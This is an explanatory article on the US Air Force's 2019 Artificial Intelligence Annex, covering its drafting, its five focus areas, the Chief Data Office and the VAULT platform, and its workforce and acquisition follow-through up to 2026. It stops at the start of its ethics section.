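# The US Air Force's 2019 Artificial Intelligence Annex to the Department of Defense AI Strategy

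## Where the annex came from and what it contains

The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is a short, unclassified policy document published on 12 September 2019. It describes how the Air Force planned to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) across its work, from office routine to combat. The annex has five focus areas: commercial technology, data, shared algorithms, the workforce, and openness with outside partners. Each has one line of effort (the military planning term for related tasks that serve one aim), one or more numbered objectives, and offices responsible for seeing that the work is done.

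The annex supplements a classified AI strategy that the Department of Defense (DoD), which includes the Army, Navy and Air Force, produced in 2018. The DoD then told each service to add its part. The Department of the Air Force (2026), the military department that has contained both the Air Force and the Space Force since December 2019, has since issued a longer AI strategy, which it cleared for publication in April 2026.

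### The Pentagon's strategy and the order for annexes

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020), a study for the RAND Corporation, reports that the DoD's 2018 National Defense Strategy made long-term competition with China and Russia the department's principal priority. The 2018 DoD AI Strategy is formally an annex to the National Defense Strategy, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The Air Force's paper is in turn an annex to the AI Strategy.

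The full DoD strategy is classified Secret. In a public summary, the Department of Defense argues that China and Russia are investing heavily in military AI, that their investments threaten American advantages, and that a military that fails to adopt AI will end up with systems that no longer protect anyone. The department planned to find suitable uses for AI, test them quickly and spread the ones that worked.

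To lead this effort, the DoD set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a Pentagon office meant to speed AI adoption across the military. It reported to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Deasy (2018) explained that the JAIC would coordinate every AI project above $15 million but would not control how the services ran or paid for their own. It would drive projects that needed several services at once. Each service would have to find the people and structure to solve its own problems, with the JAIC's help. Because the services kept so much responsibility, the Pentagon had good reason to want a written plan from each one.

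Published accounts disagree about when the strategy and the JAIC began, mostly because they date different events. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the classified strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). The law firm Covington (2018) reported that the department delivered it to Congress the same month. On 27 June Shanahan signed the memorandum that established the JAIC. GAO dates the strategy before the JAIC, while Deasy described the two as parallel. The JAIC took some months to become a working office, and in December Deasy reported that it was "up and running". The department released the unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, the date of its notice *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019).

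Congress also required a plan, in section 238 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. GAO describes that section as the mandate for the 2018 strategy, but the act became law on 13 August 2018, about two months after the strategy had reached Congress, so it can at most have confirmed work already under way.

The annex dates both the founding of the JAIC and the release of the DoD strategy to September 2018, which matches none of these dates. The most likely source of the error is a second memorandum, dated 11 September 2018, in which the deputy secretary addressed how to implement the JAIC. The Air Force wrote its annex in response to the same memorandum, which ordered the military departments, the functional combatant commands (joint headquarters with a worldwide task, such as transport, instead of a region) and others to develop and submit annexes to the strategy.

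He did not specify what the annexes should contain. The classified strategy's only instruction on their contents was to discuss the objectives it listed. A Navy official told GAO that the services had no guidance apart from the memorandum, and an official in the chief information officer's department knew of no other guidance. The Marine Corps finished an annex in March 2019 and restricted it to official use. The Navy classified its annex as Secret, and the Army produced a document in 2020 that it called a strategy. Of the three annexes from 2019, only the Air Force's is public. An Air Force official told GAO that its annex followed the general structure of the DoD strategy.

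### What the executive order added

On 11 February 2019, the day before the summary came out, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019), on American leadership in AI. Section 4 told the heads of agencies that carry out or fund AI research to treat AI as a research priority, from fiscal year 2020 onward, when "developing budget proposals and planning for the use of funds". The annex borrows that phrase almost unchanged but makes AI a priority in the Air Force's budget planning without limiting this to research and development.

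Inside Defense (2019), a trade publication, reported that the annex followed a directive in the order for each military service to "respond with tangible deliveries into future years planning". The order contains neither those words nor any instruction to the services to write annexes. When the order was issued, the deputy secretary's memorandum was already five months old and an Air Force team was at work. The order therefore explains the annex's budget language but not why the annex was written.

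### Ten months of drafting

That team was the AI cross-functional team, which Air Force leaders formed in November 2018 with members from many staff offices. Inside Defense reported the following month that its task was to write a strategy for the whole service and to consider how to build AI into all of the service's systems and processes. C4ISRNET's *Now the Air Force has an artificial intelligence team* (2018) lists 22 members, from Air Force headquarters, the Air Force Research Laboratory and other organisations, and three co-chairs. The co-chairs were Capt. Michael Kanaan, the service's enterprise lead for AI and machine learning; Leslie Perkins, the deputy chief technology officer; and a member of the team for multidomain command and control (the direction of forces in the air, in space and in cyberspace together).

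Kanaan wanted every function represented on the team, from law and personnel to maintenance and intelligence. He was also pleased with how quickly it was moving. Its members planned to meet on 7 December, less than 30 days after the team was created. By contrast, Project Maven, the military's programme for analysing drone imagery with AI, had taken nearly four months to hold its first meeting.

At an industry event on 4 December 2018, Kanaan named five principles that interested the Air Force. C4ISRNET reported them as commercial capabilities such as cloud services, training-quality data, the measurement of authoritative data, access to free algorithms, and a skilled workforce. When he spoke at a conference in Washington on 26 June 2019, C4ISRNET listed five different ones: technological barriers, data as a strategic asset, democratised access to AI, computer skills as a strategic asset,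 and "communication, transparency and cooperation". This second list matches the published annex's focus areas one for one, in the same order.

The December items moved down a level and became objectives. Objective 1.1 covers cloud and other rented computing services, 2.1 covers training-quality data, 2.2 covers authoritative data, 3.1 covers free algorithms, and 4.1 covers a technically capable workforce. The team seems to have kept its first ideas and added broader headings above them.

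The fifth focus area, on transparency and cooperation, is the only one with no counterpart in the December list. That list, as reported, mentions neither transparency nor ethics, and in the finished annex this area has one objective, fewer than any other. This is not enough to show that the team came to ethics late, because a reporter's summary of a talk can leave things out, and Kanaan did mention legal questions among the subjects the team would study. The Pentagon's summary, published between the two talks, made leadership in military ethics one of its main headings. That could have prompted the addition, though the Air Force could presumably have read the classified original much earlier. By June, Kanaan was arguing that Americans should talk about the ethics of AI every day, partly because the technology "bolsters our biases".

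He also announced in June that the Air Force planned to declassify its AI strategy, so some version of it already existed in classified form. The public text followed eleven weeks later. Matthew Donovan, the acting secretary of the Air Force, and Gen. David Goldfein, its chief of staff, signed it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases 2019 Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). The Air Force press office preferred "strategy" to "annex", and press reports use both names for the document.

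### Definition, argument and purpose

The annex opens its main text with the DoD's definition of AI, copied from the 2018 strategy: "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Its examples include recognising patterns, learning from experience and making predictions. The definition covers purely digital tools as well as the software inside autonomous vehicles and other machines. Because it depends only on what a machine can do, an old program built from hand-written rules can qualify as easily as a neural network. The Air Force did not use the executive order's definition of "artificial intelligence", which was made for budget officials and means the full extent of federal investment in the field.

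The annex bases its case for action on rivalry. Donovan and Goldfein wrote that companies already use AI widely, so no government can contain it, and that rivals are turning it into weapons to offset American strengths. The Air Force has more to lose than most because its missions depend on data and information, so its advantage will "either erode or strengthen" depending on how it adopts the technology. The annex later adds that adversaries have command economies that can absorb all the data and technology their markets produce. Near the end, it warns that second place "will be of ever diminishing value".

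Unlike the Pentagon's summary, the annex does not name China or Russia, and it gives no example of a rival's system or estimate of how far along anyone is. The argument gives a reason to hurry but little help in choosing which AI programmes to fund, since it would support almost any of them equally well. The annex gives mixed guidance on that choice. The two signatories caution at the start that AI "is not the solution to every problem", but the conclusion makes everyone in the service responsible for trying "to include AI in everything we do".

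The U.S. Air Force calls the annex an "administrative catalyst" for making AI a priority in budget proposals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Strategy Provides Pathway for AI Rollout* (2019) interpreted this to mean that the annex would drive both future budget requests and the choice of projects. The published text contains no dollar amounts, completion dates or ranking of projects. Some of that may be in an unpublished companion appendix, which the annex describes as a baseline guide for "AI prioritization and prototyping". The Air Force holds the appendix "at a different level of document designation", which could mean that it is classified or only restricted.

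### The five focus areas

The annex gives the responsible offices only as codes. The table spells them out and shortens the wording of the lines of effort.

| Focus area | Line of effort | Offices of principal responsibility | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive down technological barriers to entry | Deploy technology in ways that make full use of commercial products | Chief information officer (AF/CIO); assistant secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics (AF/AQ) | 2 |
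| 2. Recognize and treat data as a strategic asset | Keep producing training-quality data and move it securely to the right machines and people | Chief Data Office (AF/CDO) | 4 |
| 3. Democratize access to AI solutions | Develop and field varied algorithms at a speed and scale that suit the risk | Chief information officer (AF/CIO); assistant secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics (AF/AQ); Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) | 3 |
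| 4. Recruit, develop, upskill and cultivate the workforce | Develop and employ skilled, educated people | Headquarters staff for manpower, personnel and services (AF/A1) | 4 |
| 5. Increase transparency and cooperation with partners | Build public trust by leading discussion of ethical, moral and legal uses of AI | AI cross-functional team (AF AI CFT); Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) | 1 |

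The lines of effort on data and the workforce, which contain eight of the fourteen objectives, each have one responsible office. The other three each have two or three, and the annex does not indicate which one leads. The cross-functional team that the Air Force had formed to write the strategy shares responsibility for the fifth line of effort.

The annex presents these focus areas as support for four in the DoD strategy: AI for key missions, partnerships, the workforce, and military ethics and safety. Tarraf calls the Pentagon's approach "five-pronged", which is also correct, because the strategy's public summary lists five items in its "Strategic Approach" overview and four in the later chapter "Strategic Focus Areas". The item missing from the later list is a common technical foundation for the whole department, made up of shared data, reusable tools, common standards and cloud services.

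The Air Force still covered the substance of that missing item, the common foundation. Its first three focus areas deal largely with commercial computing services, searchable stores of data and shared algorithms, and its phrase about democratising access to AI also appears in the Pentagon's paragraph on the common foundation. None of the Air Force's five areas corresponds to the first of the DoD's four, the delivery of AI for key missions. The Pentagon's summary describes prototypes that predict when equipment such as the E-3 Sentry radar plane and the F-16 fighter will need maintenance, a project the Air Force was already working on. The annex does not mention that project or name any other AI system that the service was building or planned to build. If the Air Force did choose specific systems in 2019, the appendix was the natural place to list them.

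## Data access and the Chief Data Office

The Chief Data Office alone is responsible for the annex's second focus area, data. The office sets data policy and runs shared data services from Air Force headquarters. Its main task under the annex is to supply data good enough to train AI algorithms.

### The case for better data

A machine-learning algorithm finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, so it tends to fail in conditions missing from those examples. The U.S. Air Force therefore wanted data that was both plentiful and representative. It expected some to come from authoritative sources, whose records the service accepts as correct, and some from its own daily work once that work was recorded digitally.

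The annex also calls for the Air Force to supply data to algorithms, and archive it, in near real time. Algorithms need current data to be useful during an operation, and their developers need the archive to retrain them when conditions change. According to the annex, this is worthwhile only if the Air Force can trust how it obtained or generated the data.

The Air Force has reason to worry about trust partly because it expects adversaries to try to cancel any advantage that AI brings. In the annex, it promises to develop ways to "account for adversarial deception" over time. The annex does not describe this deception, but an enemy might, for instance, plant false records in the training data or use decoys to fool a finished system.

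Ownership is another obstacle to data access. The Air Force said it would reform its key performance parameters, the requirements that a new system must meet, on the principle of "government-purpose data rights". The annex does not define the term. Under Pentagon procurement rules, these rights let the government use and copy data internally without restriction, and share it with outside companies for government work but not for their own commercial use. The rights usually apply when the government and a contractor both paid for development.

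Data rights matter because the company that builds an aircraft often also builds its sensors and the software that reads them. Without strong rights, the Air Force could have the data and still be unable to give it to a competing company to train a model. Even strong rights help little if the contract never required the company to deliver the data. Putting data into the performance requirements would presumably raise the issues of rights and delivery before the Air Force signed a contract, while it still had bargaining power. None of the four numbered objectives mentions data rights or deception.

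### A small office with large plans

Gen. David Goldfein, the chief of staff who later co-signed the annex, ordered the creation of the Chief Data Office in September 2017, according to Federal News Network's *With new CDO office, Air Force aims to stand up service-wide shared data environment*. Only one other military service had a formal chief data officer at the time. The Air Force office's first head, Maj. Gen. Kim Crider, planned for about a dozen full-time government staff. In addition, $14 million would pay for a shared data environment and for data scientists, architects and engineers on contract. Crider also wanted a registry of authoritative data sources. She began with small trials, such as using personnel data to direct people to where shortages were worst.

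Eileen Vidrine, a civilian official, became chief data officer in June 2018, according to the CDO Council's *Eileen Vidrine*. The Chief Data Office reported directly to the under secretary of the Air Force, according to slides by its director of operations, Sherri Hanson, on a presentation-sharing site. Matthew Donovan, the annex's other signatory, was under secretary at the time.

Hanson writes in *Air Force Chief Data Office* that the mission directive setting out the office's duties was signed on 30 April 2019. Later Air Force documents date the directive 13 September 2019, one day after the annex came out. The service may have signed it in April and published it in September. If Hanson's date is right, the annex did not prompt the directive.

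By then the Air Force Chief Data Office already had a technical plan, the *Data Services Reference Architecture* (2019), which guides Air Force organisations in building data platforms that can exchange data. It uses the term "data jails" for old systems that lock information away from people who need it. Murray (2018) had used the same term the previous October in a briefing, *Air Force Data Reference Architecture and Platform*. Donovan signed the guide on 27 February 2019, according to the office's *Public release announcement of the Air Force Data Services Reference Architecture*, which the Air Force published on 8 May.

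### The four objectives in practice

Objective 2.1 is to set policy and standards for training-quality data. The Air Force issued two binding data policies after the annex, but neither fully meets that objective. The first, *Enterprise Data Management* (13 February 2020), is a four-page directive that made the chief data officer responsible for standard data formats, inventories and sharing. Its stated purpose is to implement the OPEN Government Data Act, a January 2019 federal law, and it mentions neither AI nor the annex.

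On 22 April 2021, the Department of the Air Force issued a fuller instruction, *Enterprise Data Sharing & Data Stewardship* (2021). It requires staff to tag data with descriptions (metadata) that help others find it and understand how they may use it. It also makes data stewards responsible for cataloguing their data, publishing quality reports and helping the Chief Data Office set quality standards. It mentions AI once, in a list of advanced uses that need widely available data. It does not define training-quality data, for example by specifying how accurately people must label images or how many different conditions a data set must cover. Hanson's slides, which probably date from mid-2019, already list a data management instruction among the office's main projects, so work on the instruction too seems to have begun before the annex.

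The instruction partly addresses the problem of contractors' data. It directs the acquisition office to work with the chief data officer on standard contract language and to ensure that programme plans include requirements for data management and sharing. Progress seems to have been slow. In its Data Strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) still listed poor knowledge of data standards in acquisitions as a problem, beginning when officials define what they need.

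Objective 2.2 is to "identify, measure, build, and simulate" authoritative data. A diagram in Glover's logistics briefing, *Data as a Strategic Capability*, illustrates why this was necessary. It shows data passing from source systems through old storage centres to users with local copies, resulting in 29 "versions of truth". The Chief Data Office had long aimed to identify the correct version. Crider had planned a registry in early 2018, and the reference architecture made finding, registering and exposing all authoritative data the office's first goal.

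Hanson reported that the office's catalogue listed 2,529 systems, 436 data sets and 3,611 data terms at its first count. The office had apparently listed many systems before it had described much of the data inside them. These counts also don't measure whether the data was accurate. In 2026 the department still listed an "inability to measure data readiness" among its problems. Neither the 2020 directive nor the 2021 instruction covers simulation, which could supply examples of events too rare or dangerous to record.

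Objective 2.3, to "model, digitize, and instrument everyday business workflows", has the least public evidence. In practice, it means putting routine work into software that records each step. The best-known example is a "datathon", an event at which groups tackle a single data problem, that the office held with AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm. The groups worked on how to schedule C-17 transport aircraft, which is closer to analysing a workflow than digitising one. Vidrine described the event in late 2020 in Defense One's *USAF primed to launch new phase of data strategy*.

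Vidrine reported a "92% scheduling accuracy rate" from automated methods. She did not explain what made a schedule accurate, how many schedules the groups tested or how well human schedulers did on the same task. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the automated methods were an improvement. The office sent the groups' ideas to the Air Force's AI Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for further work, so the result was probably closer to a prototype than a tool in daily use.

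### VAULT and the right to look

Objective 2.4 calls for "controlled and searchable data stores" of training data, open to anyone with the right credentials. It has the clearest counterpart in VAULT, the Chief Data Office's cloud platform, which is named for the aim of making data visible, accessible, understandable, linked and trusted. Before VAULT, units that wanted to try machine learning had to build their own computing environments, and many could not, according to Route Fifty's *AF VAULT holds decision-making toolkit* (2020).

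On 11 October 2019, a month after the annex, the Air Force announced new tools for the VAULT data platform. Users could now load, clean and search data and train machine-learning models there, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Chief Data Office announces capabilities for the VAULT Data Platform* (2019). Their group and role determined which data sets they could open.

The VAULT platform is older than the annex, although the timing suggests otherwise. The announcement refers to "additional capabilities", and the VAULT principles go back at least to April 2018, when Crider opened a workshop that the U.S. Air Force described in *Air Force Chief Data Office hosts inaugural workshop*. The reference architecture also included a promise of timely access for "all credentialed users" six months before a very similar promise appeared in the annex. On this objective, the annex seems to have endorsed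 a project that the office had already started.

The office's own documents give reasons other than the annex for creating the platform. Hanson's slides connect the platform to the February 2019 executive order on AI, and the October announcement connects its searchable metadata to the OPEN Government Data Act. When the Air Force later sought contractors to support VAULT, it based the requirement on the office's mission directive, according to Intelligence Community News' *US Air Force releases VAULT RFP*. The annex may still have helped the office argue for money or attention.

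By late 2020 VAULT could handle data classified up to Secret and exchange data with Vantage, the Army's equivalent. The 2021 instruction then made data sharing the default across the department, so its organisations no longer needed an agreement to share data with one another, although laws, security classification and other policies could still restrict access. The chief data officer alone could approve other exceptions and could not delegate that power. The Department of the Air Force says a memorandum of 27 April 2021 set a precedent for listing data assets in VAULT's catalogue.

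Seven companies now hold places on a VAULT support contract that runs until July 2028, according to GovCon Wire's *7 Companies Hold Spots on $762M USAF Data Platform Support Contract*. The contract is worth $762 million in total, but the Air Force places orders as it needs them and committed only $500 to each company at the start, so the total is a poor guide to what VAULT has cost.

### An illustration: one maintenance record

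To see how the four objectives fit together, suppose a hydraulic pump on a transport aircraft fails after 1,240 flight hours and a mechanic replaces it. Under objective 2.3, the mechanic records the aircraft, part, flight hours and reason for the replacement on a tablet instead of a paper form. Under objective 2.1, software checks the entry against a standard. For example, it rejects flight hours lower than the previous figure and accepts only reasons from a fixed list.

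The reason for the replacement is especially important because mechanics also replace healthy pumps on a schedule. If the records listed those replacements as failures, a model might learn to predict scheduled maintenance instead of wear. Under objective 2.2, the checked entry becomes the authoritative version and takes priority over any copy in a squadron's spreadsheet.

A data steward then adds metadata and lists the records in a searchable catalogue, as objective 2.4 requires. An analyst at another base, whose credentials cover maintenance data, finds the records and combines them with pressure readings from the same pumps. The analyst wants to predict failures within the next 50 flight hours. One pump failed at 1,240 hours, so the analyst labels its reading at 1,200 hours "will fail soon", but not its reading at 1,100 hours. The analyst trains a model on thousands of labelled readings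 to estimate the risk for pumps still in service, and tests it on aircraft that were not in the training data.

The annex also raises problems outside its objectives that could still make the project fail. If the manufacturer controls the pressure readings, the analyst may never get them, or may be unable to share them with a company that could build a better model. An enemy who could alter the readings might make worn pumps look healthy, so the analyst needs to know where each reading came from and who has changed it. The latest readings must also reach the model before the next flight for a warning to be useful.

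The Air Force was pursuing real versions of this idea before the annex. In July 2018, Crider talked about assembling data to predict maintenance problems, as Newell reported in *Crider*. As a next step for VAULT, Hanson's slides list a project on condition-based maintenance, which means servicing parts according to their measured state. By late 2020, Vidrine included it among a couple of dozen projects at the office's data lab. None of these accounts gives results.

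### From data office to data and AI office

Vidrine left in December 2021 for a year at the White House budget office and returned in January 2023 with the broader title of chief data and artificial intelligence officer. On 14 June 2023 the Department of the Air Force's *Chief Information Officer* (2023) placed the new role under the chief information officer and replaced the data office's separate mission directive. The chief data and AI officer now led policy on both data and AI, including the responsible use of AI.

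The change put data, AI policy and the computing infrastructure they depend on under one senior official, who also had to fund the data and AI officer's work. The drawback was that the data chief no longer reported directly to the under secretary. The Department of the Air Force's July 2026 directive, *Under Secretary of the Air Force*, lists three offices under that post, none of which handles data. The under secretary still has a general duty to direct investment in data management.

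The Department of the Air Force was looking for a new chief data and AI officer by June 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *US Department of Air Force Is Seeking a Chief Data and AI Officer* (2024). Susan Davenport held the job when the department announced its Data Strategy and AI strategy on 20 April 2026 in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*.

The Data Strategy says that poor tagging and cataloguing had left most of the department's data "undiscoverable and inaccessible", and that the department had no self-service catalogue for the whole organisation. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier announcements about VAULT, unless VAULT's catalogue covered too little of the data or was too hard to use. The strategy also criticises reliance on central platforms, because they often receive only incomplete feeds set up for one use.

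Its remedy is a decentralised design called a data mesh. The department would divide its data into domains, each under a general or senior civilian, and the experts closest to the data would check it, describe it and publish it for others to use. Davenport's office would provide a thin shared layer with a catalogue, search tools and access controls. The catalogue would collect descriptions from every domain, while the data stayed where it was.

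The 2026 plan departs less from 2019 than it seems to, because the reference architecture already favoured a "decentralized, organic architecture" with a central registry of metadata. The plan goes further by making each domain responsible for the quality of its data. People who work with maintenance records every day are more likely to notice a wrong entry than a headquarters office is. But the strategy also reports too few data specialists, weak support from leaders and domains whose data is not ready, so it relies on the domains to do work that many of them are not yet equipped for.

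The strategy lists the 2020 directive and the 2021 instruction among its references, but not the annex. It looks ahead to 2031 and promises "clear milestones" but doesn't publish any. Its aims include reducing the time needed to share data between domains and increasing the proportion of data with documented quality measures, but it gives no baselines or numerical targets for either.

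## Commitments on software, workforce and ethics

Besides data, the Air Force lacked other things it needed to build AI: computing power, software tools, people who could program, and some agreement about how to use the results. The annex's other four focus areas cover these needs and contain ten of its fourteen objectives.

### Renting and sharing software

The first and third focus areas concern software. The chief information officer and the assistant secretary for acquisition share responsibility for both, and the Air Force Research Laboratory joins them on the third. The Air Force questioned whether it should be the only developer and user of its technology, reasoning that companies were advancing faster than the government. It also pointed to laws that require it to embrace commercial products.

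Objective 1.1 is to rent computing through a mix of three kinds of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service, the Air Force rents basic computers and storage and installs the rest itself. With platform as a service, the cloud company also supplies the operating system and programming tools. With software as a service, it supplies a finished program, such as email. Renting would let a team use powerful computers for the few weeks it takes to train a model, instead of buying machines that would later sit idle.

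Objective 1.2 is to accept commercial standards and move towards open ones. Commercial standards are formats and practices that companies already use, and a single company may own them. An open standard is a published specification that any company can build to. The difference matters most when a contract ends, because a competitor can more easily take over a system that follows open standards.

Kanaan, who helped lead the team that drafted the annex, argued that the military paid too much for special versions of ordinary products. C4ISRNET quoted him in June 2019 as saying that "unclassified does not mean un-secured". At another event that year, he said the Air Force had no reason to see itself as "special, unique or bespoke" when it bought from companies, according to GovLoop's *Key Official Shares Air Force’s 5 AI Priorities* (2019). This argument works well for office software but less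 well for a program that must run on an aircraft without a reliable connection to a commercial cloud.

At the same event, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, called a shared cloud the "lodestar" of the Pentagon's AI work. He complained that the military was trying to add new AI to old systems and ways of working.

The third focus area covers AI programs. According to the annex, millions of algorithms are already publicly available, and many could solve persistent problems in the service's missions and business processes. Objective 3.1 is to use them. Objective 3.2 is to host the service's own tools where everyone in the Air Force can find them, so that if a programmer at one base writes a tool to sort repair reports, for example, other bases don't have to write it again.

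The annex acknowledges that adversaries will use the same free algorithms as the Air Force. Adversaries could also search the code for weaknesses or plant faults in it. The annex touches on this danger only when it mentions supply chain security. Objective 3.3 offers some protection by calling for secure environments in which staff can test prototypes and practise DevOps, where the people who write software and the people who run it work together to release small, frequent updates.

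The outputs of these environments must also carry "full provenance", a record of where they came from. If a model labeled a vehicle in a drone image as a missile launcher, the record would identify the image, the model version and its training data. If engineers later found a fault in that version, they could trace every other label it had produced.

The Air Force acted on several of these aims, although it is hard to tell how much the annex contributed. VAULT gave users a shared place to train models. Coding units called software factories appeared across the service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mulling New Career Fields for Coders, Data Analysts*, the Air Force also handed some of its IT work to companies such as Microsoft and AT&T so that the airmen who had run its networks could concentrate on cyber operations.

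### Buying AI without a rulebook

The annex describes faster buying as one purpose of its software plans, but the Air Force was slow to tell its buyers how buying AI differs from buying other things. In June 2023, GAO reported that neither the DoD nor any of the services had issued guidance specific to acquiring AI. The annex had not promised such guidance, but by then the Air Force's acquisition office had shared responsibility for two of the annex's focus areas for almost four years.

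GAO explained that ordinary software rules may not be enough for AI because traditional software follows fixed instructions, while a machine-learning model may behave unexpectedly once in use. A model that recognises submarines, for instance, needs labelled pictures of submarines from different angles, and staff must check its answers. Officials from the JAIC and the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, had warned against rushing out basic early versions of AI for combat operations. That warning is in some tension with the annex's promotion of DevOps and prototyping, though the annex limits fielding to a "risk-appropriate speed and scale".

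The Air Force's AI Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an acquisition guidebook in February 2022. Air Force officials told GAO that they had written it because there was no official guidance. Of the five services GAO examined, only the Air Force had published anything of this kind, but buyers did not have to follow the guidebook's advice.

GAO recommended that the Air Force write its own guidance, with oversight processes and clear goals, after the DoD issued department-wide guidance. The Air Force agreed, and in November 2024 its officials said they expected to finish the guidance by January 2026, after the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had issued an AI strategy. GAO lists the recommendation as open, although its latest note on the Air Force predates that date. It considers the matching recommendation to the DoD partly addressed.

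GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found a related weakness after examining 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the DoD. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. The DoD agreed to change its policy. Until it does, an Air Force buyer who negotiates a good clause on data rights or testing has no dependable way to share it with the rest of the government.

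### Programming as a foreign language

The fourth focus area covers the workforce. The U.S. Air Force called digital skills and the cultural acceptance of new technology its "biggest challenge to overcome". The headquarters staff for manpower, personnel and services is responsible for this area and has four objectives: to teach programming widely, to place people with digital skills in suitable jobs, to create incentives that attract and keep such people, and to train with the other services, companies and universities.

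The annex also says that AI "is not a means to replace people". The service expected AI to automate repetitive tasks, calculate complex equations and supply evidence to decision-makers, which would free people for work that needs critical thinking. This is a statement of intent, and the annex does not protect any particular job, estimate how many jobs would change, or explain what would happen to people whose work was mainly repetitive.

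Its most distinctive workforce idea is the Computer Language Initiative, which treats skill in a programming language as equivalent to skill in a foreign language. The military already tests people for their ability to learn foreign languages and rewards those who speak them, and Kanaan wanted similar treatment for programmers. According to Breese in *Open Code*, Kanaan argued that Python, Java and C++ each have their own vocabulary and grammar, and that the aptitude tests used to find future linguists could also be used to find future coders.

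Comparing programming to a foreign language is useful mainly for managing people. The Air Force records which pilots speak Arabic and can call on that skill while they remain pilots, but it had no such record of pilots who could program. The comparison is less convincing as a description of the skill itself, because a programmer also has to understand the problem, test the result and maintain it.

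The Air Force planned to start with a pilot through its Culture and Language Center's Language Enabled Airman Program. It would find airmen who could code and then look for work that needed their skills, such as handling personnel databases. Six to eight months later, it would use the results to consider creating new posts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Looking for Airmen Who Speak Computer*.

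The service also opened an online Computer Language Self-Assessment. Dupree's *Computer Language Self-Assessment gives Reserve Citizen Airmen unique opportunities* describes how it worked for reservists, many of whom use technical skills in civilian jobs. Reservists in any military speciality reported which computer languages they knew, and the Air Force could then select them for temporary assignments. They could, for example, help the Chief Data Office with short projects on staffing or aircraft maintenance.

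By 3 December 2019, more than 3,000 people, "from dentists to pilots", had reported that they could program, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The number supports Kanaan's claim that the service had overlooked some of its talent. But people rated themselves, and 3,000 is under 1% of the 450,000 people he said the Air Force had. The number also doesn't measure how many of them later used their skills at work.

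The initiative seems to have developed into a formal test. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, a 2021 study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a service-wide Computer Language Proficiency Test that treated coding like a foreign language for the purpose of incentive pay. The Air Force planned to add a two-character code to the records of people who showed coding skills so that commanders could find them. The study does not name the Computer Language Initiative, but the idea is the same. It is unclear how many people took the test or received extra pay.

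Congress took up a similar idea in *10 U.S.C. § 1596c* (2021), which lets the DoD pay civilian staff up to 20% above basic pay if their duties require proficiency in a programming language the department needs for national security. It is unknown whether lawmakers had the Air Force's initiative in mind.

Records of digital skills were still patchy in late 2022, when Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner interviewed more than 25 people across the services for *DOD’s Emerging Digital Workforce* (2023). By then the Air Force had created skill codes for operations research (the use of mathematics to improve decisions) and related fields. But across the DoD, such codes lacked common criteria and organisations applied them inconsistently. Officers could also list digital skills on the websites that managed their assignments, but this was voluntary, so searches could miss people who had them.

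Coders have since gained a clearer career path. The Air Force now has a speciality code for software developers, and on 5 February 2026 it began extra training for those joining certain units that write command-and-control software (Blumenstein, 2026, *C3BM launches software developer student pipeline*). This approach is more conventional than Kanaan's language initiative because it treats programming as a job for specialists instead of looking for programmers in every job.

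### Training and counting the workforce

Much of the training that followed the annex came from the Chief Data Office and focused more on data than on AI. In late 2020, the office's head, Eileen Vidrine, told Defense One that a short boot camp had given more than 70 data officers a common grounding in data governance, the rules for managing and sharing data. The Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school, was piloting an online certificate in data science, and the Air Force Academy had introduced an undergraduate major and minor in the subject that autumn.

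The boot camp helped people already responsible for data. The Academy degree would take years to produce officers, but they would eventually serve in every career field. The Air Force also offered online coding courses through Digital University, which comes closest to the annex's promise of programming education for everyone. Jones-Martin reports in *New ‘Digital Literacy’ and ‘Fosters Inclusion’ foundational competencies now in MyVector* that the Air Force later added digital literacy to the basic competencies it expects of all airmen.

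According to CSET's data, the number of civilian computer scientists in the Air Force also rose, by 43% between 2016 and 2020. Most of that period came before the annex, so the increase is better evidence of an existing trend than of the annex's influence.

The workforce commitments are difficult to judge without knowing how many AI workers the military has. In December 2023, GAO found that the DoD could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that required AI skills. The department had described the relevant work roles, but it had not assigned responsibility or set deadlines for entering them in its personnel systems, creating a qualification programme and updating its guidance. It therefore could not forecast how many more people it needed. The finding covers the whole DoD, not the Air Force specifically.

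Two of GAO's three recommendations, to assign responsibility for this work and to set a timeline, remain open. GAO considers the third, to make workforce plans consistent, partly addressed. In August 2024, the DoD said it would code the work roles by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, but it said it needed more money. As of September 2025, the department had given GAO no further information.

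Responsibility within the Air Force had spread beyond the one office the annex named. In 2021, CSET found that the directorates for analysis and for strategy shared oversight of AI talent. Gehlhaus and colleagues later listed six centres of activity, one of which was the personnel staff. Several offices can try more ideas than one can, but it is harder to tell who is accountable for the annex's four objectives.

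The department approved the Chief Data and AI Office's current workforce plan in April 2026 as part of an effort to become an "AI-first force", according to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026). The plan calls for faster hiring, financial incentives and a career track that lets technical experts advance without becoming managers. People who hold or want AI jobs would have to prove their skills, since completing a course would no longer be enough. Like the 2019 self-assessment, the plan aims to use "untapped talent already within the ranks", according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*.

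### Ethics as a subject for discussion

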